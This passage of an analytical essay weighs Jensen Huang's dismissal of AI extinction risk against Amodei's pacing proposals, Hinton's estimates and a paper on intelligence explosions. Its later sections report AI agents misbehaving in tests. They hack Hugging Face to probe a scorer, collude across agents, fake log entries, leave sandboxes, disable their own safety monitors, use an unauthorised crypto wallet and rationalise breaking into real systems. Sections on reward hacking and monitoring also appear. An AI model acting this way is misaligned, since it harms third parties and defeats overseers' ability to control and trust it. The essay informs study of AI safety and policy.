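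In May, he had similarly called a figure of 20 per cent "ridiculous". index.vn's *Jensen Huang criticizes doomsday AI predictions by industry leaders* took this as a reference to Elon Musk.

Huang is right that these figures aren't scientific measurements. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but no comparable record exists for civilisations that built advanced AI. The figures are judgements, and informed people give very different ones.

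The same objection applies to an estimate of zero. Four years without a catastrophe would be fairly likely even if the risk were high. Even at a risk of 50 per cent a year, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of getting through four years, so the record alone can't exclude that risk at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Excluding a risk of 1 per cent a year on the same basis would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. A low estimate, like a high one, has to come from an argument about how AI works and what it could do.

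There is a reasonable argument of this kind for 2030. AI systems still depend on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips, and killing everyone in so short a time would be very hard for any system. "0 per cent" may also be ordinary speech for a chance too small to worry about. But the difference between zero risk and a small risk matters for policy, because a one-in-a-thousand chance that everybody dies amounts, on average, to about 8 million deaths.

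Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that the frontier labs don't put the risk at zero either. They publish risk estimates and capability thresholds (levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards) because they don't know what the next model will do.

Huang's statements also cover different periods. The 0 per cent claim covers only the years to 2030. Whiteside reports that he also called the idea of humanity disappearing within a decade "completely false", and in July he had told Axios, without specifying a period, that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". Such certainty is harder to defend over longer periods because Huang himself expects the technology to keep improving very quickly.

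At the G20 event, Huang also said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave aside "hypothetical, theoretical harm". Yet Nvidia spends most of its effort on verification, which means looking for faults in its chips before they harm customers. Huang could answer that engineers look for specific faults, while extinction is vague. That would be a fair reason to ask for better-defined scenarios, but he would also be accepting that a hypothetical harm can sometimes justify action.

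### The harm Huang attributes to fear

On *No Priors*, Huang said that "very well respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative", which he also called a "science fiction narrative". He thought part of the damage was that the warnings were scaring people away from investments in AI that would make it "safer, more functional, more productive, and more useful to society".

He may be right in principle, since safety research needs money and frightened investors might avoid the whole industry. But investors as a group don't look frightened. In September he told Klein that $500 billion of venture capital had gone into new AI companies in the previous six months, according to 董. Nvidia's revenue doubled over the year to October. The warnings may still have discouraged some useful projects.

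Fear can also attract money to safety. On 10 September, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was "getting ready to launch some products" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Nvidia launched its own software to stop AI agents from going rogue.

Huang is also concerned about politics and public opinion. He told Stratechery in March that he had been surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated" in Washington and how much they had affected policymakers' psychology. He said polls showed AI becoming less popular with Americans, and asked his interviewer to imagine the same happening to electricity or the internet. As at CSIS, he feared that a frightened America would fall behind countries that adopted AI faster. In July he told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI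 was the greater danger.

This part of his case is more plausible, because people who distrust a technology probably use it less. It would be a strong argument if the warnings were false, but if they are partly true, some caution is justified. The argument about fear therefore can't show by itself that the warnings are wrong. Huang also said in May that apocalyptic talk can cause shortages of essential workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). That claim also depends on whether the forecasts behind the talk are well founded.

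In March Huang drew a useful distinction between "genuinely being concerned and warning people" and rhetoric that scares them, but he hasn't explained how to tell them apart. Hinton's 10 per cent estimate is a plain number without dramatic language, and Huang still called it irresponsible. If any substantial estimate of catastrophe counts as scaremongering, it is hard to see how someone who sincerely believed such an estimate could issue a warning Huang would accept.

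### How far his position has changed

At most a few weeks before his 0 per cent claim, Huang said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt they were out of control. That advice seems to conflict with the claim. Dina's headline dates it to August, but his article connects it with the All-In Summit, the September technology conference where Huang took Trump's call on stage. Huang said that apocalyptic predictions had no grounding in science, which is a narrower claim than saying the risk is zero, and he didn't adopt Trump's word "hoax".

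The two statements are technically compatible. The first is advice on what a company should do if it loses control, and the second is a prediction that the world won't end by 2030. Someone could believe the prediction partly because they expect companies to follow the advice. But then the risk is low only as long as companies notice they are losing control and stop, and nobody can be certain they always will.

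The conflict over speed is sharper. Dina reports that Huang told CBS the industry should move at full speed whatever others did, and calls this the opposite of pacing. That is a little unfair to Huang, who also told CBS, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." The second half of that sentence leaves room for a slowdown. Huang doesn't say there who decides how fast is too fast, but judging by his other statements, it would be the company itself.

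Huang has consistently said that AI work should stop if the pessimists were right. In January he said that "we should just stop everything" if God AI were the aim. In September he told Klein that labs should shut down if they couldn't contain their experiments, and in October he said that people who expect AI to end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it". He disagrees with the lab leaders mainly because he denies that there is a serious risk of extinction. He has never argued that companies should accept such a risk for the sake of progress.

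His certainty has varied more. In Nvidia's press release of 28 September he said that AI's potential "will only be realized if we solve AI safety", which implies that it is still unsolved. About two weeks later he told Fortune that the technology was "completely in our control". He may have meant that people can control AI if they properly use the means they have. Even so, his statement in the press release is more consistent with a year in which several labs' agents escaped.

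He has also become more willing to attack the motives of people who warn of catastrophe. On *No Priors* he asked what the people who described the end of the world to governments were hoping for, but when the host suggested regulatory capture, he said he didn't know. By March he was saying that the warnings helped with fundraising and sometimes with regulatory capture. In September he told CBS that the people making them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but added that he didn't know their motives. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he called such fears a "distraction" in the Klein interview, which appeared as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about risks to humanity.

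Having a motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that someone is exaggerating, and the explanation fits some critics better than others. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 and has no frontier lab to raise money for.

Huang's tone was gentler on 1 December 2026, when he appeared before members of Congress to answer questions about his personal conduct and Nvidia's business with China. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that Nvidia's board had voted unanimously to reinstate him just over a week before. "I respect those who disagree with me about the best path forward," he said in his opening statement, reproduced in Free Press Journal's *Read Jensen Huang's Full Opening Statement To Congress*. He acknowledged "real risks and difficult tradeoffs". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* notes that he also wanted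 "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed models. But the disagreement he meant was about China and open models, so his politeness isn't evidence that he had changed his mind about extinction.

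## The case made by the lab leaders and scientists he criticises

Despite their quarrel, Dario Amodei agrees with Huang that people can make AI safe by building it carefully, and he doesn't want to halt its development. But he thinks safety work is falling behind, and that labs have to slow down so it can catch up. Geoffrey Hinton is more pessimistic about where AI is heading. Many of the lab employees who have spoken up want only a way for labs to slow down if they ever need to.

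### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns that companies could lose control of AI systems, that people could use AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and that AI could seriously disrupt the economy. He also expects enormous benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. In January he had already written a 38-page essay warning of what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called "civilization-level damage". By September he had decided that spending more on safety wasn't enough and that companies also had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities.

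Amodei gives two reasons. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building its successors. He thinks this has made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. A lab used to need more researchers or more chips to speed up. If its models do the research, each better model speeds up work on the next, so the time between models shrinks. People then have less time to test each model, find out why it misbehaves and correct it.

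AI could also speed up safety research, and Amodei expects it to be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. But a lab can't just let a model judge its own trustworthiness. If people have to check the important results, safety work will speed up less than capability work.

Amodei's other reason is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't say how likely this is.

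Huang also thinks the attack exposed serious failures, but he considers them engineering problems that labs can solve. Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to treat them as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in proposals to pause AI, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his plans for that extra time: better operations, more testing, and work on alignment and interpretability, the study of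 what happens inside a model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would miss out on the benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to recognise that point and then stop. Huang's view that companies should stop if they lose control has the same weakness.

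### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's first step is to put outside evaluators inside each frontier lab. They would have the same kind of access as employees, check whether the lab follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. They would examine how the lab trains its models as well as the finished products. He suggests METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and compares the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and by November Amodei reported that it had begun working with evaluators.

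Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, while keeping export controls on chips. Each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto recounted two discouraging early reactions. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance.

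Dave Karpf thinks the plan relies too much on the companies. He believes Amodei is sincere, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he argues that all three proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. He also thinks the comparison with banks fails, because bank supervisors have legal authority. He suggests that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fifth of what its employees do will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders instead pay the evaluator as much as an Anthropic engineer, the evaluator may become loyal to them.

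Karpf's point about pay is a good one, and it applies to any inspector of a rich industry. His charge that Amodei wants self-regulation is less fair. Amodei's first essay already calls on governments to require evaluators at other labs, and the second proposes a law with five parts:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
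3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.
5. The law would provide for pacing the frontier more generally.

Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm, according to Mowshowitz, and that liability could cost Anthropic a great deal. His position is hard to reconcile with the claim that he supports only rules that help his company.

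Mowshowitz thinks it is worthwhile for the labs to let the evaluators in, but he reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. With only partial access, evaluators can still catch some failures, but they can't vouch for a whole lab.

### The employees' letter

Lab employees had raised the question of speed before Amodei's essay. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach, they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement whose only request is that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They don't say what these tools should be. One possibility is a way to check how much computing power a lab is using, so that rivals could trust an agreement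 to slow down.

The signatories don't ask any lab to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter had more than 1,200 signatures by 29 July, according to Nolan, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the number as 1,324. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* also lists Nvidia among the signatories' employers, but none of the first 20 people on the list works there.

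The signatories say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.

A lab can pause briefly on its own. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Slowing down for a year or two would be much harder, because less cautious rivals could take the lab's customers and staff. This argument also gives the labs a convenient excuse to carry on. But if it is even partly true, it weakens Huang's advice that a company should slow down when it feels out of control, because the company may know it should slow down and still be afraid to.

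The letter is good evidence that worry about speed is widespread inside the labs, but much weaker evidence of agreement on a response, since many of those who signed disagree about what should come next. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race "to survive". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

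### What Altman and Hassabis agreed to

Altman's public support came gradually. In July he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, Axios reported. When the letter came out, OpenAI said only that the world would need such pacing "at some point in the future", according to *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* in The Business Times.

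After Amodei's essay, Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This committed OpenAI to the first of Amodei's steps but not to a particular speed, and evaluators slow a lab down only if somebody acts on what they find.

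Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body in July to test frontier models across the industry. Other AI leaders endorsed the proposal, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Alberto reports that Hassabis also expressed support for Amodei's essay, and mentions a promise on evaluators from Altman but not from Hassabis. A standards body could delay an unsafe product, but a lab waiting for approval could still use the model internally to build the next one, which is the process that most worries Amodei.

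Elon Musk endorsed the essay with the words "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. On that view, a lab could delay releases without slowing recursive self-improvement.

### Hinton's estimate

Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years. He gave this range on BBC radio in December 2024, and Puresource News, a small news site, reports that he repeated it at a conference in New York around June 2026. Ezra Klein raised the 10 per cent figure with Huang in September.

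On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025, Hinton called his figure of 10 to 20 per cent a gut feeling. He reasoned that people are still the ones building these systems, and that with enough research they might find a way to make AI that never wants to harm them. In 2024 he had said that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, but that he lowered it to 10 to 20 per cent to take account of friends and colleagues who thought the risk was smaller.

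This partly supports Huang's claim that the estimate has no basis in science. But it also makes Hinton an odd example of exaggeration, because the number he usually gives is well below the one he would give if he ignored everyone else's opinions.

Hinton expects AI to become more intelligent than people. He said in New York that it would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, and Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that it could match Albert Einstein over the next 20 years. He has often pointed out that there are very few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. His usual exception is a baby, which can control its mother because she has evolved to care about it.

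He also thinks a capable agent could seek power without anything like a human will. To carry out a long task, an agent has to set itself smaller goals, and some of these help with almost any task. An agent can't finish its work if somebody switches it off, and it can usually do more with extra money, computers or access. It might therefore resist being switched off simply because it is trying to do what somebody asked.

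This argument directly answers Huang's point that AI has objectives but no will. It isn't a proof, because developers may be able to train agents to accept being switched off, and an agent may not pursue its goals so single-mindedly. But Huang can't refute it just by saying that AI is software.

Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent risk covers 30 years, whereas Huang's 0 per cent is for 2030. If Hinton's risk were the same every year, it would be about 0.4 to 0.7 per cent a year, or 1.4 to 2.9 per cent over four years. His reasoning implies that most of the danger comes later, once AI is smarter than people, so his risk for the years to 2030 should be lower still. Huang's 0 per cent is therefore closer to Hinton's view than it sounds, but they disagree much more about the decades after that.

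Other researchers worry about a much shorter period. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei and others in 2016, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

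### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Later that month, Hinton and 21 co-authors set out the case for such a short timetable in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). An intelligence explosion, as they use the term, is a period in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Those who work for companies signed in a personal capacity.

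They begin with how much AI research is already done by AI. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. These are the company's own figures, and the remaining work may be harder to automate.

Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research. A lab can't quickly train thousands more, but it can run many copies of a model. If a model became as good as a top researcher and cost about as much to run as today's best models, a leading company's existing chips could support the equivalent of millions of researchers, according to 董's Chinese account of the paper, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*.

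Progress would then keep accelerating if the returns to research effort, labelled *r* in the paper, were above 1. *r* is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Good ideas get harder to find, which lowers *r*, but more efficient software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. When *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems.

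A simple version of the model shows how much depends on *r*. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the results are:

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
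|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 per cent longer | Never |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | 33 months |
| 1.5 | 21 per cent shorter | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 28 per cent shorter | 13 months |

The paper draws on past research in three areas of AI, where the central estimates of *r* range from about 1.2 to 1.9. It concludes that if AI did all the research and *r* stayed in a similar range, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

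These are large assumptions. The estimates of *r* come from research done by people whose supply of chips was growing. AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and a million of them might spend much of their time waiting. The simple model also can't hold forever, because any *r* above 1 eventually leads to infinite efficiency. At some point *r* has to fall, and nobody knows whether that would happen after two doublings or twenty.

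Hinton and his co-authors describe their evidence as preliminary and an explosion as possible. They accept that limits on hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it, as the Greek technology site InfoCom reported, citing Axios. They attribute the view that AI research could become fully automated within a few years to "some experts". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't a co-author, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

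They worry that AI's abilities could grow faster than society can adapt, that people could permanently lose control of very powerful systems, and that one company or country could turn a small lead into overwhelming power. They write that, in the most extreme case, loss of control could lead to human extinction, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*.

They therefore want governments to make labs report how much of their research AI does, and to place auditors inside the labs. They also want regulators to be able to limit the rate of progress and interrupt dangerous experiments, and governments to have emergency plans. The case for preparing holds even if an explosion is unlikely, because governments might have only months to act if one began, and they can't write a law, hire inspectors and negotiate with China in that time.

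Huang prefers to regulate only actual harm, which works when the harm comes slowly enough for people to respond. The lab leaders and scientists he criticises argue mainly that harm from AI might come too quickly for that.

### People who belong to neither camp

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, agrees with Huang that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down. But he also calls alignment decisive, which brings him closer to Amodei on what labs have to get right. Someone can reasonably hold both views if they think each company should solve alignment at its own speed, though a company may not know it has failed until its model causes harm.

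Some of Zuckerberg's senior staff seem more worried about speed. Zhao wrote beside his signature on the employees' letter that AI was progressing at a rate "our society might not be ready for". Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed the letter and co-wrote the intelligence-explosion paper. Since the letter calls only for the ability to slow down, they could sign it without openly contradicting him.

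Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, puts the risk of extinction near zero. He is more afraid that a few closed labs will end up controlling AI. His view is striking given that OpenAI's agents had just hacked his company, but the attack fits his argument fairly well, since a closed lab's models did the damage and Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

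Hinton and his co-authors also fear concentrated power, but they would have governments watch the labs closely. Delangue's concern would instead support spreading the technology through open-weight models, which would make it harder for one company to dominate and also harder for anybody to slow AI down. Delangue has a commercial interest in this approach, since his company hosts open models and has agreed to let Nvidia buy it.

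Some critics attribute the lab leaders' warnings entirely to self-interest. Alberto notes that one common reading of Amodei's essay was that it advertised Anthropic before its share sale, while other readers thought pacing didn't go nearly far enough. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic and xAI were calling for restraint while raising or seeking large sums from investors.

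The same suspicion applies at least as strongly to Huang as to Amodei, so it isn't a reason to believe one over the other. It also explains some of the labs' behaviour poorly, because a lab that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to tell them that its product might escape its control.

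## What incidents and forecasts show about loss of control

The hacking incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far on Huang's claim that containing AI agents is ordinary engineering. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because ending civilisation would take far more than breaking into a company's servers. People mostly judge that risk from forecasts, which Huang calls unscientific.

### The attack on Hugging Face

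In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI explained in its technical report that it ran the agents in a sandbox but without the filters that block hacking in its products, to measure their full ability.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

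Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and others on its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. It said the only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

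Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July by cutting the agents off. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

### What the agents were trying to do

Some of the tests were impossible, so an agent could pass them only by cheating. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

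The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

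OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, saying the agents were looking for solutions online. Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were looking for reference answers. The METR and Redwood team has better evidence for its account, because it read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that many had already concluded their task had no solution. On either account, the agents were pursuing a good test score. That fits both Huang's view that AI has objectives but no will and Hinton's argument that an agent can do serious harm while pursuing an objective somebody gave it.

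Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. The investigators found that these agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

Many agents also aimed to falsify the record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all those the investigators noticed were small tests. The agents always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring, but a false record can mislead people too. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors read, but the outside team found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI had given them.

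The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to let unreliable AI models do much of the reading. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. They couldn't run the prototype themselves, and they didn't examine how training had produced its behaviour. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their editorial decisions. Their account is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did in those few days, but much weaker evidence of why the models behave this way.

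### Incidents at other labs and in government tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the tests. In the most serious case, Claude reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

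Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, Google confirmed a report that its Gemini models had hacked three companies earlier in the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. Meta has also said that its AI got into systems where it didn't belong, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own in late July. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for the code, but a human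 maintainer rejected it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from its sandbox. It found no resulting harm and couldn't tell to what extent the agents believed they were still in an exercise, but it called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

The rates differ widely. Anthropic's six runs amount to a rate of about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's ten amount to about 1 in 12. For Mythos 5 alone, AISI's rate was 9 runs out of 43, or about 1 in 5. But AISI used a single hard challenge with open internet access, and some of its prompts wrongly indicated to the agent that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Anthropic's total covers a much larger set of runs. None of these rates estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

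METR has also compiled a list of 44 cases in which agents from the major developers defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported. METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that there may be much worse cases that companies have not reported or even noticed.

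### The evidence that better engineering would have been enough

Nolan reported Huang's claim that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The record of the attack gives several reasons to accept that claim.

OpenAI had plenty of warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a hacking test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared service until it went down. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, though its security leaders still didn't understand what the message board meant. A more careful lab would probably have stopped the tests in June.

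People saw an alarm and dismissed it, so the automatic quarantine that Hong described would have helped. That makes Nvidia's claim that its safety software could have stopped the breach more plausible, though it is still a seller's claim made after the attack.

OpenAI's later experiments support the same conclusion. The company found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran these tests itself and designed them after it knew what had gone wrong.

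Anthropic's incidents are the easiest to attribute to ordinary error. The company had connected a test to the internet by mistake, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The newest of the three models involved also stopped on its own once it identified its target as real. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents aren't a proper comparison between models, so this is only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

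### The evidence that the problem goes deeper

Huang's critics point out that the agents kept getting round the repairs. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July agents had built a new message board and reached the internet again.

It apparently happened again after the much larger security effort that followed the attack. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the state of California alleges that on 20 September an agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, IBTimes UK reported. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. If the account is right, detection was much faster than in July, when it took more than a week, but containment still failed, and so did the automatic shutdown.

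The models' own behaviour is also a concern. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had broken into a real company's system, but never stopped because of this. Mythos 5 noticed that it might be on the real internet and that, if so, publishing its malicious software would be wrong, but it persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Better isolation would have prevented the damage in both cases without making the models more trustworthy.

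OpenAI's report suggests that such behaviour comes from training. Its models sometimes cheated or broke into parts of their training environment, and the scoring system rewarded them because it counted the task as done. Attempts to probe the environment became more common over one of the training runs behind the prototype. Yoshua Bengio gave a similar explanation in a September essay, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. If the scoring program misses a cheat, the model is rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again.

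Huang could fairly reply that this is also an engineering problem, since he told Klein that the attack had exposed failures of alignment as well as containment. But it is harder than building a better sandbox, because a lab has to notice cheating to stop rewarding it, and a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

OpenAI has been slow to notice even the incidents it now knows about. By mid-October it had publicly listed 19, most of them from May or June, and it had found or disclosed most of those only months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Its recorded reasoning includes doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from accessing the live internet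 during training and testing and extended its monitoring.

Later disclosures are harder to blame on permissive hacking tests. In October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*, OpenAI revealed that two agents on internal coding jobs had disabled or weakened the systems meant to catch their misbehaviour. The company said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

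The full number of incidents is probably higher. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though the company had made only 27 cases public when the state sued on 16 November. These cases were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the state's claims. According to KPBS, OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major lab has found.

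In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra went further than the report she had co-written, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and saying it might be the last one people get. OpenAI also called the attack a warning shot.

Huang is right that each of the best-documented incidents had causes that somebody could have removed. Investigators find such causes in most plane crashes and industrial accidents too, so this doesn't show that labs will remove the next set in time. The critics are also right that capable agents sometimes do things they recognise as forbidden. The effects so far have been small enough for people to reverse, but the incidents don't show how much worse the problem would get with more capable models.

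### How close this came to a lasting loss of control

People use "loss of control" for very different things. California applies it to test incidents that may have lasted minutes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, uses it only for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

By that definition the Hugging Face attack wasn't a loss of control, because the agents didn't prevent people from switching them off, although they had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models by 23 July, but it found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

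The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working independently. It also found that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring. It described wide disagreement among experts about how likely such a loss of control is. The report came out before the summer's incidents, so its assessment of current systems may already be out of date.

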